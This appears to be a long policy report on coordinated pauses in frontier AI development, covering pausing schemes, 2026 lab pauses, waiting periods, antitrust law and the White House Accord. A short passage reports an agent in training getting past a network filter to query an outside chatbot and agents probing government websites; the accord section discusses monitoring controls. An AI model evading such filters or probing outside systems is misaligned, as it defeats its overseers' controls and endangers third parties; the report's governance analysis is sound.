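Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least. They think the law should eventually require pauses, and that a mutual auditor is the best option developers might realistically accept in the meantime. An auditor may also reduce the risk of breaking competition law, because the developers would not have to deal with one another directly.

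The penalty in a pausing agreement works like Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, since a developer can pay it and continue development. If a pause would cost a developer $2 billion and the penalty is $500 million, the developer saves $1.5 billion by breaking the contract. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, which helps only if the rate is high enough.

Developers could also use different auditors, but then any one auditor could stop the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett expect that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. They also worry that leading developers might trigger one dishonestly to hold back competitors. To address this, they propose open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers.

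Honest mistakes can also trigger a pause. Suppose five labs each submit two models a year, and 2 per cent of safe models fail the safety test by accident. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, and each false alarm would stop all five labs. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm a failure would reduce that chance to 0.4 per cent. But if each test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, the two together would confirm only 81 per cent. A sensible compromise is for the lab with the failed model to stop at once and the others to stop if the second test confirms the failure.

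One objection to a pause is that developers might keep improving their methods on small models and then apply everything at once when the pause ends, causing a sudden jump in capability. Another is that safety research can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, improves both safety and capability. Alaga and Schuett would limit the compute and data available for safety work during a pause, and cap how much that work may increase capability.

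They were less worried that a pause would let China catch up. In 2023 they expected pauses to be too short for that, and they thought US export controls would hold Chinese companies back. They also thought those companies had less reason to build frontier language models because they feared their government's reaction. The last point no longer holds for companies such as DeepSeek. Amodei now says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A pause of several months could therefore use up much of that lead.

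Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that their case for the scheme was mostly theoretical, since nobody had tried it. But they cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt frontier development, according to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*. The company had dropped its own pledge to pause earlier that year. It said a joint pause would require agreement among several well-resourced frontier labs, rules for starting and lifting the pause, and someone to oversee it. It thought that one lab pausing alone would achieve little beyond changing who was in the lead.

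Anthropic also wanted proof that everyone had stopped. It compared the problem to nuclear treaties but considered it harder because, as quoted in To Vima, "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treated the June post as a call for multilateral arms control.

Since Anthropic objected to pausing alone, its reasoning implies that it should pause if its main rivals verifiably did. This still falls short of a conditional promise. The post identifies four parts of a pause clause (parties, trigger, release condition and overseer) but specifies none of them, so Anthropic could always reply that one more rival had to join or that the proof was not good enough.

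OpenAI has had a clause that works in the opposite direction. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change.

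Conditional promises to pause can spread restraint from one lab to the next. Suppose lab A will pause whatever the others do, B will pause once one other lab has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A's pause brings in B, then C, D and E. But if C instead waits for three, the chain stops after B. If A also waits for another lab, nobody pauses, even though each of the five would pause if the others did. A lab that pauses alone can therefore achieve more than Anthropic suggested in June, if its pause would trigger promises other labs have made.

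A right to relax safeguards spreads in the same way, and usually takes less to trigger. Suppose five labs have safeguards that score 10 out of 10, and each may relax to one point above its least careful rival. If one of them releases a model with safeguards that score 2, the other four may all go down to 3.

A pause clause that requires every rival to join is also harder to trigger. If a company has five rivals and each is independently 80 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all five pause is 33 per cent. If each rival is independently only 10 per cent likely to release a dangerous model without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent.

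OpenAI's conditions would slow such a slide, but several labs could each pass the test of overall risk and still raise that risk considerably together. Suppose a rival's release gives attackers a 10 per cent chance of success, and each further lab that relaxes adds 2 percentage points. If OpenAI treats any increase under 3 points as negligible, it may relax. Three other labs using the same rule may relax too, and together the four raise the risk from 10 to 18 per cent. A joint agreement could avoid this by assessing all the relaxations together and ending them when the rival restores its safeguards.

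OpenAI made a very different promise about rivals in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger, according to the Charter, might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This "stop and assist" promise would remove one competitor from a race and let the leader slow down too. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify. If two labs had the same clause and each considered itself the more careful, neither would stop. The promise also fits poorly with OpenAI's recent position. In its November statement on shared limits, the company wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work on common standards.

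### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work in 2026, without any joint clause.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training of GPT-6 Astra to prepare it for release; the largest planned training run | Other training, and products already on sale | Over after a little more than two weeks; the largest run restarted later |
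| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January at the earliest | Research, and use of existing models | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | Better filters against misuse |

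OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express reported in mid-September that the largest run was still on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the run's restart to 28 August.

The September pause was broader, but its wording is ambiguous. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference (running a finished model), then all training of these models had to stop. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI could continue training these models without tools.

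News agencies also disagreed about what triggered the pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it, and that the company would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The company had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the pause on general releases will last until filters against misuse improve.

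Neither company put a figure on the cost. OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wrote of "costly delays", as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and considered six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day, but the essay contained much other news, so the rise may not reflect investors' view of the delay. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier, and a smaller lab might find the same delay much harder to afford.

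Anthropic was using the time partly to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Mathur also reports that the company had fixed over 18,000 security problems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

The delay probably did much less to slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours a much longer slowdown.

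A six-week pause in pretraining can amount to a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continued. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers discovered in the meantime, which is the jump that Alaga and Schuett warned about. As a partial safeguard, before Anthropic uses major new methods in training, it checks whether they are safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models. A joint pause clause that covered only pretraining would have the same gap, so negotiators should include research on better training methods in the fixed core.

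### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In the essay that announced the delay, Amodei also rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Less than six months earlier, his company had said that the option to pause would be good for the world.

The June post said that a pause needs agreement among labs and a way to verify it. Neither existed in November, so "infeasible" is easy to reconcile with the post, but "undesirable" is harder. A verified pause that included Chinese labs would meet Amodei's concern about authoritarian states, and a short one would only postpone the benefits of AI. If his belief that companies can build AI safely were enough, no pause would be necessary, with or without rivals.

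He may mean that a pause is undesirable now. In June Anthropic asked for the option to pause, and a company can want that option without wanting to use it yet. On this reading the two statements are consistent, but neither describes the circumstances in which Anthropic would want to pause.

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief works like a very short pause clause. Anthropic is the only party, its own belief is the trigger, and there is no release condition. Because the promise does not depend on rivals, it looks firmer than anything in the June post. However, Anthropic argued in June that a lab pausing alone mainly hands the lead to someone else, and it could make the same argument when the promise came due.

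Lifland wants to stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then make a major effort to reach an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead. If Amodei is right that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, there is less need to wait for China to agree.

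### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a waiting period as an alternative to a general pause, and Anthropic has adopted one "as an experiment". For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei suggests that legislation start with 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency increase the period substantially.

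Häggström calculates that waiting 14 days per generation would gain 84 days in total, if AI needs six more generations to escape human control and all progress stops during each wait. He objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company at risk of destroying the world should delay unconditionally.

Progress would not stop completely, though, because the lab can continue with its previous model. Suppose research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the lab still does as much as it would have done in *w*/*r* days with the new model. It therefore loses

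*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old speed | 5 days | 30 days |
| 3 times the old speed | 9 days | 60 days |

A waiting period sets a lab back more as its models become more useful for research, which is also when the danger of runaway self-improvement is greatest. A fixed delay in pretraining does not adjust this way.

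The table also suggests why a lab might accept a 14-day wait unilaterally but want a 90-day wait to be required by law. At 1.5 times the old speed, six generations of 14-day waits would put it 28 days behind a rival that never waits. With 90-day waits, it would fall 180 days behind, enough to use up a six-month lead.

Lifland used a more detailed model and generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In his median results, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimates are very uncertain, but even five months is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The agency would probably need much longer waiting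 periods to gain that much time.

Days of waiting are easy to trade, but only if every lab counts them the same way. The proposed legal rule covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant a gain of 10 per cent, a lab could release a series of models that each improved by 5 per cent and never have to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this.

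Anthropic's waiting period starts "after training", so a lab with the same rule might use an unfinished version of the model for research while training continued. The parties would need to agree on a start date that covers unfinished versions. They would also need to agree on which safety work is exempt, because some of it makes models more capable.

With those terms fixed, labs could bargain over the number of days above a minimum. Suppose the minimum is 30 days and the normal period is 60. A lab might shorten its wait by 15 days by letting outside evaluators test its model during training, since they would need less time afterwards. It should not get the same reduction by paying into a research fund, because the money would not help anyone examine that model.

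But giving evaluators early access cannot replace the whole waiting period. The wait gives people time to examine a model before it shapes its successor, and early access can partly serve that purpose. The wait also slows the race between labs, and a lab that waits only 5 days speeds it up again, however thoroughly outsiders have tested its model. The 30-day minimum therefore has to bind every lab.

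## What competition law lets rivals agree

A minimum waiting period that binds every lab is also an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to prevent such agreements. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and leaders of the other three publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

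The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to the companies agreeing to do so. US law draws the same distinction.

### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show that there was an agreement. In most cases, the court then applies the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against the harm. Under the per se rule, it condemns the agreement without considering any justification. Courts keep this rule mainly for fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output, because these nearly always hurt buyers.

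An output restriction is an agreement to limit the production, development or availability of a product. Suppose five labs that each planned to release a model in March agree to wait until June. Customers lose three months' use of the models, and no lab loses business to a faster rival. An agreement among five oil producers to shut their wells for three months would affect their customers in much the same way. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that if a court treated the pause as an output restriction, it would never consider the evidence on safety.

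Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to restrictions on televised college football, because teams cannot offer a contest without agreeing on some rules. Labs can sell models without agreeing to pause, so this precedent gives them little help. Courts may also hesitate to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar type of arrangement, such as a pause triggered by a failed safety test.

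Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their damages. If a pause cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for three months, the damages would total $60 million, and labs that lost in court would owe $180 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials have promised not to prosecute.

### The terms in order of risk

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. He also thinks that joint testing, incident reports and most other safety cooperation would probably survive a competition-law challenge. The table puts all of these on one scale. That scale and the table's last column are inferences from his reasoning.

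| Term | Legal exposure | Reason | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses by itself | Very low | There is no agreement | A private understanding that others will follow |
| Shared safety research | Low | Courts would probably weigh its benefits | Exchanging prices, release dates or product plans |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | The rule of reason usually applies | Tests that only the largest labs can afford, or a joint promise not to sell models that fail |
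| Separate contracts with a mutual auditor | Substantial | One lab's failed test stops another lab's work | An auditor free to call a pause without objective criteria |
| Formal agreement to pause | Highest | Rivals directly agree to limit development and supply | A pause with no link to a specific danger |
| Pause that the law requires | Very low | The labs are obeying the law | An agreement to wait longer than the law requires |

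Felstead only partly shares Alaga and Schuett's hope that a mutual auditor would reduce the legal risk. Each lab would still have promised to stop when a rival's model fails, so a court could treat the separate contracts as a joint restriction. Independent tests that leave the auditor no discretion would strengthen the argument for the rule of reason.

Promises that depend on what rivals do fall between the first and fifth rows. If lab A announces a pause and lab B then decides to follow, B's decision probably counts as independent, because courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as an agreement. If A announces that it will pause once B does, and B publicly accepts, a plaintiff can describe the exchange as an offer and an acceptance. The September lawsuit uses public statements in roughly this way, although supporting an essay is very different from accepting a specific limit.

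OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it involves both unilateral and joint conduct. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Assisting the rival would turn a unilateral decision into a possible agreement to restrict output.

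Competition law also limits what labs can offer each other in a trade. If lab A accepts a longer waiting period in return for lab B's promise to stay out of the market for business software, they have divided a market, which is illegal per se. An agreement to charge a minimum price to fund safety research would be price fixing, however well the labs spent the money. Trading one safety measure for another carries less legal risk, but a waiting period delays a product's release, so labs that bargain over its length are still negotiating output.

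### What makes a pause work also proves the agreement

Felstead's central point is that the features of an effective pause are also the evidence a plaintiff needs. Under the five-lab clause on cyberattacks, for example, all five labs stop training when any party's model passes the test. The written commitment proves that the labs agreed. The notice that one lab's model has passed shows why the other four stopped, and the inspection records establish that they stopped and for how long. A penalty for restarting early suggests that at least one lab would have preferred to continue.

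The labs could remove these features, but they would also lose the protection. Without a written commitment, notice, inspection or penalty, each lab could only guess what its rivals were doing.

How much competition law matters depends on the labs' incentives. In an assurance game, where each lab prefers restraint as long as the others show it too, public safety policies and published test results might be enough, and these carry little legal risk. Competition law interferes most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab gains by defecting whatever the others do. Voluntary restraint is least likely to last there, so the agreement needs penalties, and these make it look most like a cartel.

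### The safety defence

Even if the labs persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, they still need a benefit that the court will count, and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that safety may not qualify. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from bidding against one another on price, which the society argued would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition was dangerous.

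Labs that blame unsafe AI on the race between them would make nearly the same argument. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, thinks the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition at all. The contributor also worries that if safety can excuse a restriction, companies will soon offer other social goals as excuses.

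The labs could instead argue that a pause is good for competition. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which protects restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate joint project.

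Suppose a two-month pause would remove a 10 per cent chance of an accident that shuts down every lab for 30 months. The pause would prevent an expected loss of three months of output, so after subtracting the two months of the pause itself, output rises by one month on average. If the chance is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5 months and the pause reduces output by half a month on average. That result stays the same even if the accident would also kill thousands of people who never used the product. Lawrence's argument can therefore justify some pauses, but it omits harm to outsiders, as the two labs did when they traded away clauses the public needed.

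Felstead suggests that a court might treat frontier AI differently because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. Customers who dislike a risky model can choose another, but their neighbours have no say in which model they use.

This distinction is weaker than it appears, because a bridge collapse can also harm people who didn't hire the engineer, and the society still lost its public safety argument. Frontier labs have a better case on the scale of the harm, and perhaps on the lack of anyone else to prevent it, since Anthropic says that no institution yet has the authority and technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous. But a judge could accept both points and conclude that Congress should create such an institution. A company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on this argument, particularly since testing it could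 take years.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, whom Clubic also quotes, thinks the labs made their position worse by talking about slowing down. They could have presented shared safety procedures as the purpose and later releases as a consequence. That framing would help if the procedures were real and the delay lasted only as long as they required. Redescribing a fixed six-month pause would do very little, because courts look at an agreement's effects.

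### Cooperation already under way

Labs already cooperate on some of the less risky terms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that funds independent safety research. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information. The sharing is voluntary, and the forum has published few details of how it works.

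Antitrust worries have limited what the members discuss. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's outputs. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify it and had not discussed how to counter it "given existing antitrust concerns", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. SpaceXAI and smaller developers are outside the forum, so even a complete exchange among members would leave gaps.

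OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025. Felstead suggests they may have used models already available to the public because they feared regulators. Commercial secrecy is another plausible reason, and it would remain even if the law changed.

The companies disagree about how much the law prevents. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane may be right about talking, but the companies might still need a waiver to agree on a pause. A waiver that covered only conversations would not protect a slowdown that resulted from them.

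### Official guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal competition law, published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000. The agencies would presume a project lawful if it fell within a "safety zone". One zone covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and another covered research that competed with at least three independent projects. A safety agreement among all the leading labs would probably fail both tests. More usefully, the agencies promised to apply the rule of reason to restrictions that a genuine joint project reasonably needed.

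The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines. RAND, the Law Reform Institute and several other organisations asked them to cover AI safety. On 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as under way. Just Security wrote in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites later reports that the Justice Department was considering an update. In mid-November most of the Chamber's experts still opposed an antitrust exemption, but many saw value in guidance.

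Officials have been more open to cooperation than to antitrust exemptions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. This was his personal opinion, but he heads an agency that would help write the guidance.

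In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. A similar statement could cover vulnerabilities in AI models. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A similar statement would therefore help with the lower-risk commitments in the table, but it would not settle whether rivals may agree to a pause.

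A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department would probably respond to a specific plan. The process often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency but reasonable for a pause clause that the parties write in advance. Neither a letter nor general guidelines would stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

### Standards bodies and a narrow exemption

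The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures and standards organisations some protection. Courts must judge their covered activities under the rule of reason, and ventures and organisations that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. In the 10-million-subscriber example, damages would fall from $180 million to $60 million. But the act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it probably would not cover a pause.

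Felstead suggests exploring whether a mutual auditor could qualify as a standards organisation. That status might protect the auditor when it writes the test, but the act's definition of such an organisation excludes the companies that take part in it. Those companies would still need a separate defence for a promise to stop when a model fails. Felstead also suggests amending the act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and follow a transparent, reviewable process.

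A bill from July 2026 goes further. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which has bipartisan sponsors, would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address six kinds of AI risk, including help with weapons, loss of human control and dangerous autonomous self-improvement. Just Security's article is by two writers from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill, so the article's confident claim that companies could not abuse the protection deserves some caution.

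The safeguards are substantial, though. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay and prove in court that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. The department could also ask a court to stop them. The exclusivity requirement may be the hardest for a lab to meet, because a company short of computing power benefits commercially when its rivals wait, even if its safety concerns are sincere. Few labs could rely on the protection if a mixed motive disqualified them, but ignoring mixed motives would make it easier to abuse.

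Senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Opposition has been strong. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

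### A legal duty and the freedom to exceed it

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified threshold, labs that stopped would be obeying the law, so a plaintiff could not call it a conspiracy and the labs would not have to prove their motives. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may improve the chances of federal AI law, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading House bill as adding disclosure and audits for self-improvement, neither of which would require labs to stop.

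Such a duty protects labs from competition law only for the conduct it requires. If the law sets a waiting period of 60 days and the labs agree among themselves on 90, the extra 30 days are still an agreement to restrict output. A fixed legal minimum with bargaining above it protects outsiders well, but it also needs a provision that lets a regulator approve the bargains.

On paper, European law is somewhat more open to the labs' arguments. Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that promote technical or economic progress if they meet several conditions, including giving consumers a fair share of the benefit. An EU regulation also favours joint research between companies with complementary skills. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks, so rivals don't need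 to agree on those duties.

But the European Commission has fined several carmakers that worked together on technology to reduce emissions, because they agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fines at about $1 billion. Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US antitrust division, sees a similar danger for AI companies if they agree not to deploy safety measures. Labs that jointly promised to wait exactly 60 days and no longer could face the same problem. A joint text should therefore expressly allow any party to adopt stricter safeguards or wait longer without the others' consent.

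## How the bargains are struck

A joint text is easy to write if it sets hardly any common standard and leaves every party free to be stricter. Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed such a text on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei published his plan for pacing the frontier. The European Union's code for AI models and the US federal bill still under negotiation have been harder to write, because both carry legal consequences.

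### The White House Accord

Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for Anthropic, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. The heads of Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and Google (Sundar Pichai) also signed. Despite its name, the accord covers today's frontier models. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

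Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
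4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers are the same for everyone, but each company decides what its controls must achieve. Suppose company A's monitoring catches 95 per cent of a model's attempts to reach outside systems, company B's catches 60 per cent, and each company designed its monitoring to catch that share. Both auditors can truthfully report that the controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so nobody is responsible for comparing A with B.

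Amodei's September plan asked for more.

| Subject | Amodei's plan, 12 September | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors | Embedded in each company, with ongoing access like an employee's | An external auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |
| What they assess | Safety practices, commitments, incidents, finished models and training processes | Whether the company's own controls work |
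| Common standards | Companies in democratic countries agree on them | Companies meet regularly to work on them |
| Pace of development | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Other governments | Coordination, including with authoritarian states | Nothing |

Amodei had not asked for a single shared auditor either, and named METR only as an example of an evaluator. The accord's largest omission is pace, the subject of his essay. He had defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it. The accord keeps a version of the outside confirmation but has no provision for giving companies enough time.

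The international step also disappeared. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei had ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing before release and then a limit on the speed of self-improvement. The White House dealt with China separately, through an incident hotline that Amodei later welcomed.

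Trump had publicly rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants the United States to keep its lead over China, so he probably would not have signed a text that limited the pace of AI development. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies already took or had promised some of the measures, so they gave up little in return for his approval. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (both quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

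The accord came closer than earlier texts to a joint agreement, but most of it is a parallel pledge. Its opening declaration makes every company responsible for "its own technology", and the companies' only joint promise is to meet. If one company dismissed its auditor, the other five would have the same duties as before and no remedy. InfoCom reports that Amodei has argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, which fairly describes a weakest-link obligation.

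Several executives attended the White House meeting without signing. Hindustan Times names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. It gives no reasons, so they may have refused or may never have been asked. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter most, because both companies signed the 2023 pledges and the Seoul text and have published their own capability thresholds. Nvidia signed, so training frontier models can't have been the only test for joining.

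On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Date | What is due | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announcement of a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
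| 31 January 2027 | First review of compliance by a committee of the board | "Will aim to" |

Under this timetable, the auditor can arrive a month before the standards it is supposed to check. The board committee's review is due on the same day as the standards, so the committee may have little to review at its first meeting beyond a list of appointments. No law requires the companies to meet these dates. The standards are also "internal", so there could be six different sets unless the companies use their regular meetings to agree on a shared minimum.

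### The European code, in three parts

The European Union bargained from a stronger position because its AI Act was already law. The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups.

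The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to every developer of a general-purpose model. The third applies only to developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. A later draft narrowed the third chapter by moving large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks for companies to consider.

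Companies could sign by chapter, and the Commission's first list, from August 2025, shows three different choices.

| Choice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others |
| Safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| None of it | Meta, and the leading Chinese developers |

xAI supported the safety chapter but objected that the copyright terms overreached and that other parts would hurt innovation. Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

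Signing the code is mainly a convenience. The Commission checks signatories against the code, which gives them a known standard and less paperwork, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply, but it must show this by other means and can expect more requests for information. In this report's terms, the duty is fixed and the method of proving compliance is tradable. xAI is still bound by the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

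Separate chapters make it easier to win partial support, but they also let companies skip chapters they would have accepted as part of a package. Suppose company A gains 3 from the safety chapter and loses 5 from the copyright chapter. A would refuse a single package, because it would lose 2 overall, but it will sign the safety chapter alone. Company B loses 1 from the safety chapter and gains 3 from the copyright chapter. B would accept the package for a net gain of 2, but if it can choose, it signs only the copyright chapter. Splitting the code therefore gains A's signature on the safety chapter but loses B's. For a weakest-link duty, this would be a bad result if B were the riskier company, though the Act limits the damage because B still has the underlying duty.

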